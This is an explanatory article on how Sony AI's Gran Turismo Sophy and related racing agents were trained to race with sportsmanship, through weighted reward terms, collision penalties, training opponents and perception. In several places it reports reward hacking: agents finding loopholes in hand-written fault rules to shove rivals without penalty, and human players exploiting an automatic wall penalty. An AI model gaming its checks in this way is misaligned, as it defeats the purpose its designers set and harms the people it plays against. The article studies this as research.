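# Specifying etiquette and sportsmanship for learned agents in commercial games

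## What does it mean for a game agent to be a good sport?

A good sport competes hard and still observes the manners that players expect of one another. Developers of commercial video games have had to get this conduct from learned agents, game-playing programs whose behaviour comes from training, by trial and error or by copying people, and not from hand-written rules. Just over a week before an exhibition race in July 2021, expert players at the studio Polyphony Digital drove against the latest versions of Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent the research company Sony AI had trained for the studio's driving game Gran Turismo Sport. The agents pushed cars out of the way and blocked too aggressively. According to Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the feedback was that they would be expelled for poor sportsmanship if they drove that way in the real event.

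The Gran Turismo agents were already very fast, but they lacked etiquette, and nobody had an exact description of it to train them on. Chess and Go programs do not have this problem because they cannot jostle their opponents. In Scientific American's *AI Outraces Human Champs at the Video Game Gran Turismo* (2022), Peter Wurman, a director at Sony AI, said that in most games the environment sets the rules and protects the players from each other, whereas racing cars run very close together and the agent has to learn a refined etiquette. It must respect its opponents without simply giving way to them.

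### How a program learns to race

Suppose a program, the agent, drives one car, a person drives the car two metres ahead, and both are approaching a right-hand corner. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that drives in such races. Ten times a second, it receives new values for its own speed and tyre loads, the shape of the next six seconds of track, and the position and velocity of each nearby car. It returns two numbers, one for steering and one for throttle or brake. The trained function that maps what the agent observes to what it does is the policy.

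A reward function gives the agent a number after each step. A simple one for the corner might award one point for every metre of progress and subtract points for touching the other car. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the agent drives the corner thousands of times, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with a high long-run total more likely. No one shows the agent how to overtake. If diving down the inside and leaning on the other car earns the most points, training will tend to produce a policy that does this.

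"Long-run total" has an exact meaning. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, training raises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number a little below one that makes later rewards count for less. Sophy's was 0.9896. At ten steps a second, a reward one second away keeps about 90 per cent of its value, a reward ten seconds away about 35 per cent, and a reward thirty seconds away about 4 per cent. This matters for conduct. If the only cost of a shove were a time penalty half a minute later, the shove would look almost free, which is a good reason to attach the cost to the contact itself.

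The agent also needs opponents to train against. In self-play it races copies of itself, which takes few resources and works well for chess and Go. In the corner example, the copy ahead always brakes about where the agent would. A person may brake a fraction of a second earlier, and an agent that has raced only copies of itself will run into the back of the car. In imitation learning, the policy instead learns from recordings of people taking the corner and reproduces what they did, including their bad habits. The best-known commercial example is Forza's Drivatars, opponents modelled on real players' driving.

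Older computer opponents mostly run on scripts. A script for our corner might say that if a car is alongside, the program must not turn in. When testers complain that the computer car cuts people off, a designer finds that line and edits it. A learned agent has no such line to edit. The networks behind the version of Sophy that raced in October 2021 had four hidden layers of 2,048 units each, with more than twelve million adjustable weights between those layers alone, and no single weight controls shoving. Designers can change the reward, the training opponents or the information the agent receives, but then they must train it again. Wurman and colleagues needed 21 PlayStations for between seven and twelve days to train policies that could drive in traffic, and a retrained policy might well have a different fault.

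### Rules that software can check, and norms that it cannot

Some racing rules are easy for software to enforce. Gran Turismo Sport treats a car as off course when three or more of its tyres are out of bounds, which the game engine can test at every instant. The FIA's *Olympic Virtual Series* (2021), the regulations for a 2021 competition held in the same game, counts a driver as off the track only if no part of the car remains in contact with it. (The FIA, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile, is the world governing body of motor sport.) The definitions differ, but both are hard rules, exact enough for software to apply without help. The FIA even barred anyone from overruling the automatic track-limit penalties.

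A soft norm is a standard of conduct that people recognise and enforce by judgement but that has no exact written definition. Whether the contact at our corner was acceptable depends on such a norm. The same FIA regulations partly define what is acceptable by listing fifteen sorts of incident, several with measurements. For example, a driver must leave one car's width for a rival alongside, and "alongside" means that at least a third of the car behind overlaps the car in front. But other entries depend on cause, such as an opponent losing a place "due to your collision", and the last entry is simply "other unsportsmanlike conduct". The regulations are also inconsistent about blocking. One article forbids more than one change of direction to defend a position, while the list counts more than two as an incident.

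An agent can follow a game's hard rules and still be a bad sport, as human players have shown. In a 2022 round of the official Gran Turismo online series, drivers found that the automatic penalty for sliding along a wall did not apply if their car touched another car just before it hit the barrier. Some of them cooperated to arrange the touch and went round the outside of the corner at excess speed. GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo Driver Points Wiped After Widespread "Wall Riding" in Online Series* reports that Polyphony Digital afterwards set those drivers' points for the round to zero. They had kept within the rule as the software applied it but had plainly broken the norm behind it. An agent that searches for reward over thousands of hours is at least as likely to find gaps like this. Exploiting them is usually called reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that the designers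 did not intend.

Automatic checks can also penalize players who did nothing wrong. Gran Turismo Sport gave each player a sportsmanship rating, and Kotaku pointed out that a collision lowered a driver's rating even when someone else had hit them. The software could detect contact but had no way to determine who was at fault.

### What stewards do

In organised racing, human referees called stewards review incidents and decide who, if anyone, is to blame and deserves a penalty. The 2021 regulations called for three stewards, allowed them video and electronic aids, and ruled out appeals. In the Sophy races, the game enforced a penalty by slowing the car to 100 kilometres an hour in a marked zone for the length of the penalty. A little unintentional contact is common, and stewards let it pass. According to Wurman and colleagues, stewards consider, among other things, how the contact affects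 the immediate future of the cars involved. A contact sensor would register a harmless tap on the straight the same way as an equally hard tap that spins the other car in the middle of a corner, but a steward would judge them very differently.

Real motor sport has gone furthest in trying to write this judgement down, so its documents are a fair test of how much can be written. The FIA's *Formula 1 Driving Standards Guidelines* (2026) includes some very specific guidance. For example, a driver overtaking on the inside may claim room only if their front axle is at least level with the other car's mirror before and at the apex, the innermost point of the corner. The document also lists ten questions about how the incident unfolded, including whether the move was "optimistic", whether anyone tried to avoid the collision, and what the drivers could "reasonably see, know, or anticipate". Its heading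 states that these are guidelines and not regulations. Both the 2025 and 2026 editions acknowledge that many incidents need subjective judgement. The 2026 edition follows this with four caveats, one of which is that a car being overtaken cannot simply "disappear".

Garry Connelly, who chairs the Formula 1 stewards, explained in the FIA's *Guiding principles* (2025) why two incidents that look alike on television can end in different penalties. Stewards also have car telemetry, the drivers' radio messages and camera footage that the public never sees. They raise or lower a penalty within a range, and occasionally outside it, for aggravating or mitigating circumstances. They are more tolerant of multi-car incidents early in the first lap.

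This list is hard to turn into a reward function. Relative speed is easy to compute, but whether a driver could have completed a move that ended in a crash is a hypothetical question, and deciding what a driver could have anticipated requires a judgment about another person's mind. Stewards also reach a verdict after watching what the contact led to, while the reward function must return a value within a tenth of a second. Even the stewards' verdicts are open to dispute. GTPlanet's *Competitors and Viewers Criticize Stewarding at FIA GT Championship's Nurburgring World Tour* describes a driver at a Gran Turismo live event who objected to a penalty so loudly, while still racing, that he almost drowned out the commentators.

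### Four notions of good conduct

A complaint about an opponent's behaviour may be about etiquette, sportsmanship, fairness or legibility. Etiquette is the set of soft norms for conduct during play, such as leaving room for a car alongside. Sportsmanship is broader and means competing hard while following etiquette and treating opponents fairly. Fairness between a person and a machine concerns the terms of the contest, above all whether both have comparable information, controls and reflexes. Legibility is how easily a human player can tell what an agent intends from its actions or signals.

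An agent can have one of these qualities and lack another. When Sony AI trained an agent with very large penalties for collisions, it pulled over to the side of the road, let the other cars go by and then drove round alone. It had good etiquette but no sportsmanship, because it had stopped competing. A race without any contact can still be unfair. Sophy perceived the cars behind it as clearly as the cars in front, while its human opponents had to use their mirrors or press a button to look back. Slowing an agent's reactions and narrowing its view would make the race fairer, but the agent could still push opponents off the road.

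Legibility is also separate from the other three. After the July 2021 events, the racing driver Igor Fraga said that Sophy took lines through corners that human players had never realised were possible. A car on such a line may leave everyone plenty of room and still be hard for the driver beside it to predict. Formula 1 has a rule for one version of this problem. Once a defending driver starts to brake, that driver may not change direction except to follow the racing line, so the driver behind can better predict where the car will go. Conversely, an opponent can be easy to predict and still behave badly, for example by ramming you at every corner.

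### Why the size of a penalty is a decision about values

The obvious way to teach an agent etiquette is to subtract points for breaches. This is a form of reward shaping, the addition of terms to the reward function either to guide learning or to change the resulting behaviour. These two purposes conflict, and a result from 1999 shows exactly what distinguishes them.

Suppose the real goal is to win the race. A beginner agent almost never wins, so the designer adds a bonus of 10 points for each overtake to guide its learning. The agent can now overtake, let the rival back through and overtake again, collecting 10 points each time. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the 1999 result, recounts a similar case in which a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles because doing so earned it shaping reward.

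Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state of the game. Then, whenever the game moves from state s to state s', add

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Let Φ be 10 when our agent is ahead of its rival and 0 when it is behind. Overtaking now earns a reward of 10γ. If the agent loses the place again on the next step, it receives a penalty of 10, which is discounted to 10γ because it comes one step later, so the loop adds nothing to the total reward. The same cancellation happens in any sequence of states, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. Over a whole run, for a bounded Φ, only −Φ(s₀) remains, the negative of the starting state's potential, which no action can change. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount,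 so the best policy is still the best. The paper also proves a converse, that any other added reward may change the best policy unless the designer can assume something further about the task.

A penalty for contact is not of this form, and it would be useless if it were, because its purpose is to replace a best policy that includes the shove with one that doesn't. The size of the penalty determines which policy becomes best. Suppose a successful pass at our corner gains 20 metres, or 20 points, the attempt carries a probability p of contact, and contact loses the agent c points. The agent gains on average by trying the pass when p × c is less than 20. With c at 10, the pass is worth trying even if contact is certain, so the penalty changes nothing. With c at 40, the agent should try any pass with less than an even chance of contact. At 400 the limit is 5 per cent, and at 4,000 it is half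 of one per cent, by which point the agent will hardly go near another car.

(The first of these cases is a reminder that the converse says "may". *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem by describing all the changes of reward that leave the best policies alone in a particular task, and here a penalty of 10 is one of them.)

No theorem gives the right value of c. Choosing it means deciding how many metres of progress a bump is worth, and so how much risk the agent may impose on the person ahead to improve its own result. A steward makes that trade-off case by case and has to give reasons, whereas the designer of a reward function makes it in advance for every corner and every opponent. Wurman and colleagues describe Sophy's reward as a hand-tuned sum of weighted terms, and some of that tuning involved small ethical decisions, whether or not anyone thought of them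 that way.

### A laboratory contest and a game on sale

In 2021 Sophy raced against some of the best Gran Turismo players in the world, under stewards, to test whether it could win. A customer buys the game to enjoy it, usually plays without a referee, and is probably not very fast. Wurman and colleagues plot the best laps of more than 17,700 players driving the same car on one track, and the times range from 114 to 160 seconds. Sophy's average lap there was about equal to the best human lap on record. A player who needs 124 seconds would fall about ten seconds behind in one lap. The two cars would never be side by side again, so the question of whether the agent leaves enough room would not come up.

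So a commercial agent has to be slower, or at least beatable, which puts it back among human drivers, where the soft norms apply. Scientific American reported in 2022 that a version for the public would have to be challenging but beatable, even for players well below championship level. Even Emily Jones, a world finalist who raced against the original, said that it made her feel a little powerless. That is acceptable in a demonstration but a poor result in Gran Turismo 7, whose manual promises rewards for "just having fun and playing the game".

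The norms may also shift with skill. The 2026 FIA guidelines hold junior drivers to the same written standards as Formula 1 drivers but recommend less tolerance in applying them, because inexperience makes accidents more likely. A game company might reasonably want more tolerance for novices who hit the computer's car, since they are paying customers who are still learning where to brake.

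## How did Gran Turismo Sophy's reward turn racing etiquette into numbers?

The reward that trained Gran Turismo Sophy in 2021 had eight components, and only three of them dealt with contact between cars. After every step, a tenth of a second of driving, the training software compared the state of the race before the step with the state after it. It computed a number for each component, multiplied that number by a weight and added up the results:

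R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₈R₈

Wurman and colleagues tuned the weights by hand, separately for each of the three tracks. No track used all eight components. Only Sarthe, the Le Mans circuit, where the cars exceed 300 kilometres an hour, had a penalty for unsporting collisions, but it had no penalty for tyre slip.

| Component | What one step adds or subtracts, before weighting |
|---|---|
| Course progress | Adds the metres gained along the track |
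| Off-course penalty | Subtracts time off course × speed squared (at Sarthe, × speed) |
| Wall penalty | Subtracts time touching a wall × speed squared |
| Tyre-slip penalty | Subtracts the total slip of the four tyres |
| Passing bonus | Adds metres gained on nearby opponents and subtracts metres lost to them |
| Any-collision penalty | Subtracts 1 for contact with another car |
| Rear-end penalty | Subtracts the squared difference in velocity on contact with a car ahead |
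| Unsporting-collision penalty | Subtracts 1 for contact that was probably the agent's fault |

### Learning to drive alone

Course progress is the main component of the reward. The software projects the car's position onto the track's centre line and adds one point for each metre gained, so a car travelling at 60 metres per second earns six points a step. It adds nothing while the car is off course, which reduces the incentive to cut corners.

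The off-course penalty multiplies the time spent off course by the square of the speed in kilometres per hour. One whole step off course at 300 kilometres per hour gives 0.1 × 300² = 9,000 before weighting. Values that large were a problem at Sarthe, where the cars are very fast and the corners are easy to cut, so the team used speed there without squaring it, which gives 30 for the same step. They also doubled the penalty in the difficult first and last chicanes (tight runs of alternating bends). On another track, a solo agent trained without the off-course penalty lapped more slowly and broke the track limits far more often.

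The wall penalty has the same form but uses time against the wall instead of time off course. The squared speed term comes from an earlier Gran Turismo agent. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that, with a fixed penalty for touching a wall, the agent either ignored the penalty or braked to a standstill to avoid it, depending on the penalty's size. The researchers then scaled the penalty to the car's kinetic energy instead. Both problems returned when the agent had to race other cars.

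The reward penalises tyre slip to help the agent keep control of the car. For each tyre, the software multiplies the slip ratio, capped at 1, by the angle between the direction the tyre slips and the direction it points. It then subtracts the sum over the four tyres from the reward.

### Paying the agent to overtake

An agent with only these components had little reason to win. If the car ahead was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it, which earned plenty of progress without the risk of a crash. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a passing bonus:

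R_ps = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Lᵢ′) × max(nᵢ, nᵢ′)

The sum is over all opponents i. Lᵢ is the distance in metres along the centre line from the agent to opponent i, positive if the opponent is ahead and negative if behind. A prime marks the value after the step. The indicator nᵢ is 1 if opponent i is no more than 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind, and 0 otherwise. Because the formula uses the larger of nᵢ and nᵢ′, the bonus counts if the opponent was in range at the start or end of the step.

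If a rival is 5 metres ahead before the step and 4 metres ahead after it, the agent earns 1 point. If the rival pulls away to 6 metres, the agent loses 1 point. A complete pass, from 40 metres behind the rival to 20 metres in front, earns 60 points.

Because the agent loses as much reward for falling back as it gains for moving ahead, it cannot accumulate reward by repeatedly passing a rival and dropping back. The bonus is very close to the kind of shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell described, which leaves the best policy unchanged. If the potential is the agent's lead over the rival, −Lᵢ, the bonus lacks only the discount factor γ. When the bonus is summed over time, this omission leaves a remainder of (1 − γ) times the lead at each step, or about one per cent of the lead. Within the 60-metre window, the bonus therefore has the same effect on the ranking of policies as a small regular reward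 for being ahead, and it changes the best policy, as intended.

The bonus has no condition about contact, so a pass made by shoving earns the same bonus as a clean one. Sophy's designers used separate penalties to discourage contact. *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2021), one of Sophy's forerunners, also used a separate collision penalty, and one adjustable number traded it against the aggressiveness of an overtake. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, by contrast, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 200 reward functions for the later game Gran Turismo 7, and 59 per cent of them contained a component that rewarded only overtakes without a collision.

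### Three penalties for contact

The any-collision penalty is the simplest of the three:

R_c = −maxᵢ cᵢ′

Here cᵢ′ is 1 if the agent has collided with opponent i by the end of the step and 0 otherwise. Because the formula takes the maximum rather than the sum, hitting two cars at once brings the same penalty as hitting one. The penalty doesn't depend on the force of the impact or on who caused it.

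Running into the back of another car was one of the commoner ways to make an opponent lose control and to earn a penalty from the stewards, so it has a term of its own:

R_r = −Σᵢ cᵢ′ × aᵢ′ × ‖v′ − vᵢ′‖²

The new indicator aᵢ′ is 1 if opponent i is ahead of the agent along the track and 0 otherwise. The agent's velocity v′ and the opponent's velocity vᵢ′ are vectors, which have a direction as well as a size. The double bars stand for the length of the difference between them. When both cars point the same way, that length is the closing speed.

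The unsporting-collision penalty, which only Sarthe used, is

R_uc = −maxᵢ u(s′, i)

where s′ is the state after the step and u is a hand-written test that returns 1 or 0. On a straight, it returns 1 if the agent rear-ended or sideswiped opponent i. In a curve, it returns 1 for any collision with opponent i except one in which the opponent ran into the back of the agent.

The rear-end and unsporting penalties are rough judgements of fault, and both err on the side of penalising the agent. The rear-end penalty applies even if the car ahead braked for no reason. In a curve, the unsporting penalty is the same whether the agent slides into an opponent's side or the opponent slides into the agent's.

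The rear-end penalty rises steeply because it uses the square of the difference in velocity. For example, if the agent runs into the back of a car at a closing speed of 2 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, the raw penalty is 2² = 4. At five times that speed, 10 metres per second, the penalty is 25 times as large, 10² = 100.

The weights determine how much this matters relative to the rest of the reward. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*, trained a camera-based agent for Gran Turismo 7 with a close relative of Sophy's reward. Their weights were 1 for progress, 3 for overtaking, 6 for any contact and 0.5 for the squared difference in speed. With these values, speeds in metres per second and contact that lasts a single step, the gentle bump loses the agent 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 points and the hard one 6 + 0.5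 × 100 = 56, equivalent to 8 and 56 metres of progress. Most of the penalty comes from the flat term below a closing speed of about 3.5 metres per second, and from the squared term above it. A complete pass earns 3 × 60 = 180 points, so on these numbers even the hard bump would be worth it if ramming were the only way past.

### From the timid agent to the aggressive one

Sony AI arrived at the three penalties after several months of failed attempts. It began with a single penalty for any collision, whoever caused it. In the first tests against expert players at Polyphony Digital, the resulting agent was sometimes too cautious. It braked while another car was passing it, braked too early when following someone, and gave way when opponents came near. Good players would soon have learned to exploit this by driving at the agent.

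To see the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to let the traffic go by. This was a sensible response because the penalties also covered collisions that opponents caused, which the agent could only be sure of avoiding by staying away from other cars.

The obvious remedy was to penalise the agent only for collisions it caused. The game reported contact but not blame, so the team needed a way to judge fault automatically. They considered training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict which car, if any, was at fault, but dropped the idea because they had too few labelled incidents. In Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), the researcher Alisa Devlic recalls that the team had neither precisely defined rules nor a dataset to learn from.

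The Sophy team wrote rules by hand, using the few incidents they had and conversations with stewards who judge esports races. They tried several versions, and in every one the agent found ways to collide with opponents without incurring the penalty.

If a rule always puts the car behind at fault, an agent in front can swerve across a faster rival's path as late as it likes without being blamed for any collision that follows. According to Sony AI, this kind of loophole-finding was what went wrong in the test at Polyphony Digital just over a week before the July 2021 event.

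In the remaining week, the team went back to penalising every collision, this time only slightly, and added the two larger penalties for clear offences. The any-collision penalty was meant to close the loopholes. The larger penalties let the team punish bad driving more heavily without making the agent timid again, as a higher any-collision penalty would have. Sarthe needed the extra unsporting-collision penalty because collisions were especially hard to avoid there and, as Wurman and colleagues report, increasing the any-collision penalty made the agent very timid.

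The new agents still committed fouls. In the July event, they committed two collision infractions and received one warning, while the human team committed one infraction. At Sarthe in the October rematch, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. A human team that raced hard might have had a similar record, and the agents were not disqualified.

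Sony AI also published an interactive plot that gives some idea of what the October agent had learned. It shows how much future reward the agent predicted for each combination of steering and throttle with an opponent alongside on a straight. If the user drags the agent's car closer to the opponent, driving straight on remains the preferred action. The predicted reward drops sharply only for steering into the other car, so the agent had learned to avoid collisions but not to keep away from opponents.

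### Where the agent turns timid

The earlier break-even calculation helps explain why a penalty for every collision can make an agent so timid. A pass that gains g points (20 in that example) is worth attempting only while the probability of a collision is below g/c, where c is the penalty.

Opponents, however, cause some collisions. Suppose, again as an illustration, that opponents drive into a passing car 5 per cent of the time whatever the agent does. With practice the agent can eliminate its own mistakes, but not these collisions. If c is more than 20 / 0.05 = 400 points, the expected penalty for these collisions alone exceeds the value of the pass, and even a perfect driver should stay behind. If c is below 400, an agent that is timid at first can become bolder as it improves.

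Designers can do this arithmetic before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) recommends evaluating a reward function separately from the learning algorithm and offers eight sanity checks for finding flaws. A check on break-even points would have warned designers about the car at the roadside, but not about the loopholes, which came from situations the rule writers had not thought of.

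### What happened when the penalties were removed

To test the collision penalties, Wurman and colleagues trained some versions of the October agent without the any-collision penalty and others with no collision penalties at all. Each policy then drove for a team of four against four copies of the October agent in ten seven-lap races at Sarthe.

They recorded the average team score and the number of "questionable collisions", which they describe as a rough indication of possible penalties. The exhibition's points system awards 39 points in total, so a score of 19.5 is a tie. The agents became notably more aggressive as penalties were removed. The scale for questionable collisions goes up to 120 on this chart, but only to 50 on a companion chart that compares different training opponents in the same kind of race.

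The test drivers and stewards judged all the versions with missing penalties much too unsportsmanlike, including the agents that kept the penalties for clear offences and lacked only the any-collision penalty.

### Why the cruder penalty worked better

A flat collision penalty, which ignores blame, produced better manners than rules that tried to assign it, probably because of the kind of mistake each makes. Fault rules sometimes fail to penalize an agent that caused a collision, and during training the agent can learn to seek out situations where this happens. A flat penalty sometimes punishes an agent that did nothing wrong, but the agent cannot benefit from that.

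This is also why a rule's accuracy on recorded collisions doesn't reliably predict how well it will work as a reward. Suppose a rule matches the stewards' decisions on 95 of 100 incidents from human races. Human drivers have no reason to seek out the other five, but an agent in training tries thousands of variations and repeats whatever increases its reward. If one of those five incidents is a shove that does so, the agent may start shoving all the time, and the rule will then misjudge most of the agent's collisions.

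Raising the penalty doesn't help with this, because the penalty doesn't apply to a collision that the rule doesn't cover. A flat penalty sets a minimum deduction for all contact.

In the example with the 2025 weights, a pass was worth far more than the flat penalty for a bump. The small penalty is probably still enough because a skilled agent has a good alternative to shoving. Suppose a shove always works, gains 20 points and escapes the fault rules, while a skilled agent can pass cleanly nine times out of ten, for an average gain of 18 points. Without a flat penalty, shoving is better by 2 points. With a flat penalty of 6, the shove gains only 14 points, while the clean pass still gains nearly 18 after allowing for the occasional accidental touch. The penalty only has to outweigh the advantage of shoving over passing cleanly, which may be small, rather than the whole value of the pass. An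 agent that can pass cleanly only half the time would average just 10 points from trying, so it would still do better by shoving.

On this account, skill reduces both problems. A more skilled agent can pass cleanly with less risk, so a flat penalty discourages it less, and more reliably, so it gains less by shoving. This fits Sony AI's own explanation, which is that the timidity did not return with the any-collision penalty because the agent was more competent around other cars and had a better set of training opponents.

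The removal experiment is consistent with this explanation, because the agents trained without the any-collision penalty still had the selective penalties and drove badly. However, removing a penalty also lowers the total penalty for contact, which alone could make an agent more aggressive. A better test would remove the any-collision penalty and raise the others to compensate. If the agents still drove badly, the cause would be the gaps in the fault rules rather than a lower total penalty.

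A later experiment confirms that penalty size matters a good deal. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had experts rank recordings of Gran Turismo 7 races from most aggressive to most timid. They then used software to find weights for overtaking and for squared-speed collisions that fitted the rankings, with one set for an aggressive style and one for a timid style. They trained new agents with these weights and raced them at Sarthe in each of the game's 552 cars, starting last against 19 ordinary computer drivers.

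| Style | Overtaking weight | Collision weight | Result compared with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Aggressive | about 2.7 | close to 0 | More collisions and more excursions off the track, with no significant gain in finishing position |
| Timid | 0 | about 2.4 | Fewer collisions, fewer attempts to overtake and a worse finishing position |

Both of the 2021 failures appear here even though the rules about fault did not change. The experiment changed two weights at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers also chose which policies to evaluate partly by how strongly each showed the intended style, although they used the same procedure for the default reward. The aggressive agents' finishing positions still suggest that barging gains little. Muslimani and colleagues point out that heavy contact can cause spins and that running off the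 track slows the car. If so, a small penalty might well be enough to discourage barging, at least against these opponents.

A later version of Sophy's reward combined a penalty based on fault with one that applied regardless of fault, which suggests that "crude beats accurate" is too simple a lesson. Ma and colleagues list the components of the reward for the version of Sophy they used as a baseline in 2025. One is a "complex penalty that tries to determine collision fault" and, if the agent is at fault, subtracts the squared difference in velocity. Another is a constant penalty for any collision with another car. The judgement of fault affected only the extra amount subtracted, so an agent wrongly cleared of fault was still penalised for the collision.

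The crude penalty was never tested against a good method of assigning blame. It beat a series of hand-written rules based on very few incidents, but the classifier had not been built. A classifier trained on thousands of stewards' decisions might have done better, or it might have had loopholes of its own that were harder to find.

### Getting the weights right

Someone still has to choose the weights, and people are not very good at it. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose weights for a simpler task, landing a simulated spacecraft on a pad. The reward for this task also has eight components. The participants saw recordings of good and bad landings and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. Five of them worked without a score for how well their weights agreed with an expert's preferences, and they made about 50 adjustments each on average.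 Spacecraft trained with four of these five participants' rewards never landed on the pad, while the one trained with the fifth succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

Reward weights that look almost equivalent can produce noticeably different racing etiquette. Ma and colleagues took two of their language model's weaker reward functions, adjusted the weights until the rewards correlated almost perfectly with those from a successful function, and trained new agents. In one of the two cases, the agent finished higher than before but collided more, and its behaviour did not match what the successful function had produced. A correlation over a sample of recorded driving may barely reflect the rare moments when two cars touch.

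The weights also depend on the rest of the system. Lee and colleagues gave overtaking a weight of 3 in 2025, while the default in the 2026 experiment was 0.5. Both gave squared-speed collisions a weight of 0.5. Neither set is a general rule for weighing places gained against cars hit.

Designers can also wait until after training to decide how aggressive the agent should be. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gran Turismo 7 agent whose aggressiveness the user can set when it races. The reward includes a penalty region around each opponent, and two numbers determine the region's size. The training software draws new values for these numbers at the start of each practice run and gives them to the agent along with its other observations, so a single policy learns to drive at many levels of aggressiveness. The designers still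 have to choose the range of settings, but they can test different settings on the track without retraining the agent.

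## What besides the reward made Gran Turismo Sophy race cleanly?

Two agents trained with the same reward can learn quite different manners if their opponents drive differently. The reward function sets the penalty for a collision, but the other drivers help determine how often collisions happen, and the agent learns from both. Suppose again that a pass is worth 20 points, and that any contact loses the agent 100. If opponents drive into a passing car 5 per cent of the time, the pass is well worth trying. At 30 per cent, collisions take away 30 points on average, which is more than the pass is worth, so the agent should stay behind.

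Sony AI had to choose Sophy's training opponents as carefully as its penalties. It also had to decide how the agent would perceive other cars, which situations it would practise and which of the trained policies would race.

### Why racing against copies was not enough

Wurman and colleagues write that self-play alone was inadequate, partly because a driver's mistake can harm an opponent. In chess, a poor move benefits the opponent, but if a driver brakes too early and the car behind runs into them, the stewards may well penalise the car behind.

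The agent can run into the car of a person who brakes only slightly earlier than a copy of the agent would. Suppose both cars can slow by 20 metres per second every second, and the person in front brakes a fifth of a second early. If the agent brakes at its usual point, it closes on the car ahead 4 metres per second faster than it would close on a copy. A five-metre gap can disappear in about a second.

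Recent work on drone racing shows that manners learned in this way can depend on the particular opponents an agent trained with. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained racing drones in simulation by several methods. In one, four drones with separate policies learned together and became almost perfect at avoiding each other because they settled on compatible racing lines. But when the researchers raced each policy against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60 per cent of the race on average.

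The best method, called league play, drew three-quarters of the opponents from earlier versions of the learning agent and the rest from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Sixteen were snapshots of drones that had trained together. The other four had trained alone, purely for speed, and did not perceive other drones. When copies of the same policy raced each other, with up to eight drones in a race, league-trained policies crashed 23 per cent of the time on average, compared with 78 per cent for policies trained alone. The fixed pool mattered most in crowded races. With four drones, agents trained only against their own earlier versions did about as well.

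The league-trained drones also flew nine races against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, with only one mid-air contact between an agent and the pilot. That is encouraging, but Schaepper was usually behind the agents, so they had little need to avoid him. The researchers also didn't race the other kinds of agent against him, so the result can't show that league play made the agents safe around a person.

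### Three sets of training opponents

Sophy trained against the game's own computer drivers, which are fairly slow, and agents that the team had kept from earlier experiments. To see how much this mixture mattered, the team trained new agents from scratch with three different sets of opponents, five agents per set:

- only the game's built-in drivers
- earlier agents that were prone to cause accidents
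- the mixture used for the October 2021 agent, which combined built-in drivers with well-behaved earlier agents

Each new agent then raced against copies of the October agent at Sarthe, in the same format as the penalty experiment and with the same two measures, team score and questionable collisions.

The agents trained against the mixture of opponents did best on both measures. Those trained only against built-in drivers had middling scores and caused many collisions. According to Sony AI, the built-in drivers behaved too much alike for the agents to learn how to deal with anyone else.

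The agents trained among aggressive drivers were too timid to be competitive. Sony AI describes this as a kind of "learned helplessness", the psychological term for the passivity of people or animals that have found they can't prevent harm. Being near another car in training had often led to a collision, so the agents learned to keep away. They resembled the agent that pulled over to the roadside, but their timidity came from their opponents rather than from an enormous penalty.

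The test probably favoured agents trained with the mixture somewhat, because the opposing team consisted of copies of an agent that had also trained with it and so drove in a familiar style. But unfamiliar opponents alone would not explain why one of the other groups became rough and the other timid. The different lessons the two groups learned in training explain this better.

The drone experiment suggests that a few reckless opponents can be useful. If the researchers drew evenly from their pool, about one opponent in twenty was a drone that ignored all the others. Geles and colleagues credit these drones with making the league-trained agents more robust. An agent can learn to avoid reckless drivers by meeting them occasionally, but it may learn not to race if all its opponents are reckless.

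Training opponents can also be too weak. On the last lap at Sarthe in July 2021, one of the agents passed Tomoaki Yamanaka for second place, but Yamanaka soon passed it back. The logs showed that the agent had braked and let him through. According to Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022), the agent's training opponents could not catch up once they were behind, so it had little experience of being overtaken. For the October rematch, the team built a series of better agents as sparring partners and checked that they were well behaved.

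Sophy practised only against opponents that could perceive cars on every side, which probably helped the humans it raced. As Wurman and colleagues point out, this meant it didn't deliberately exploit human blind spots. By the same reasoning, it had no opportunity to learn to make allowances for them.

### Perceiving the other cars

An agent that cannot tell whether the car ahead is slowing down has to leave a large gap or risk hitting it. With better information, it can drive closer without hitting the car more often. Sony AI tried three ways of representing nearby cars in the network's input.

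The first was a simplified version of lidar, the laser ranging system on many self-driving cars. The game cast up to two dozen imaginary rays from the agent's car, and each returned the distance to the nearest opponent in its path. A car could go undetected between two rays or behind another car. The distances also did not directly show an opponent's speed or whether two rays had hit the same car.

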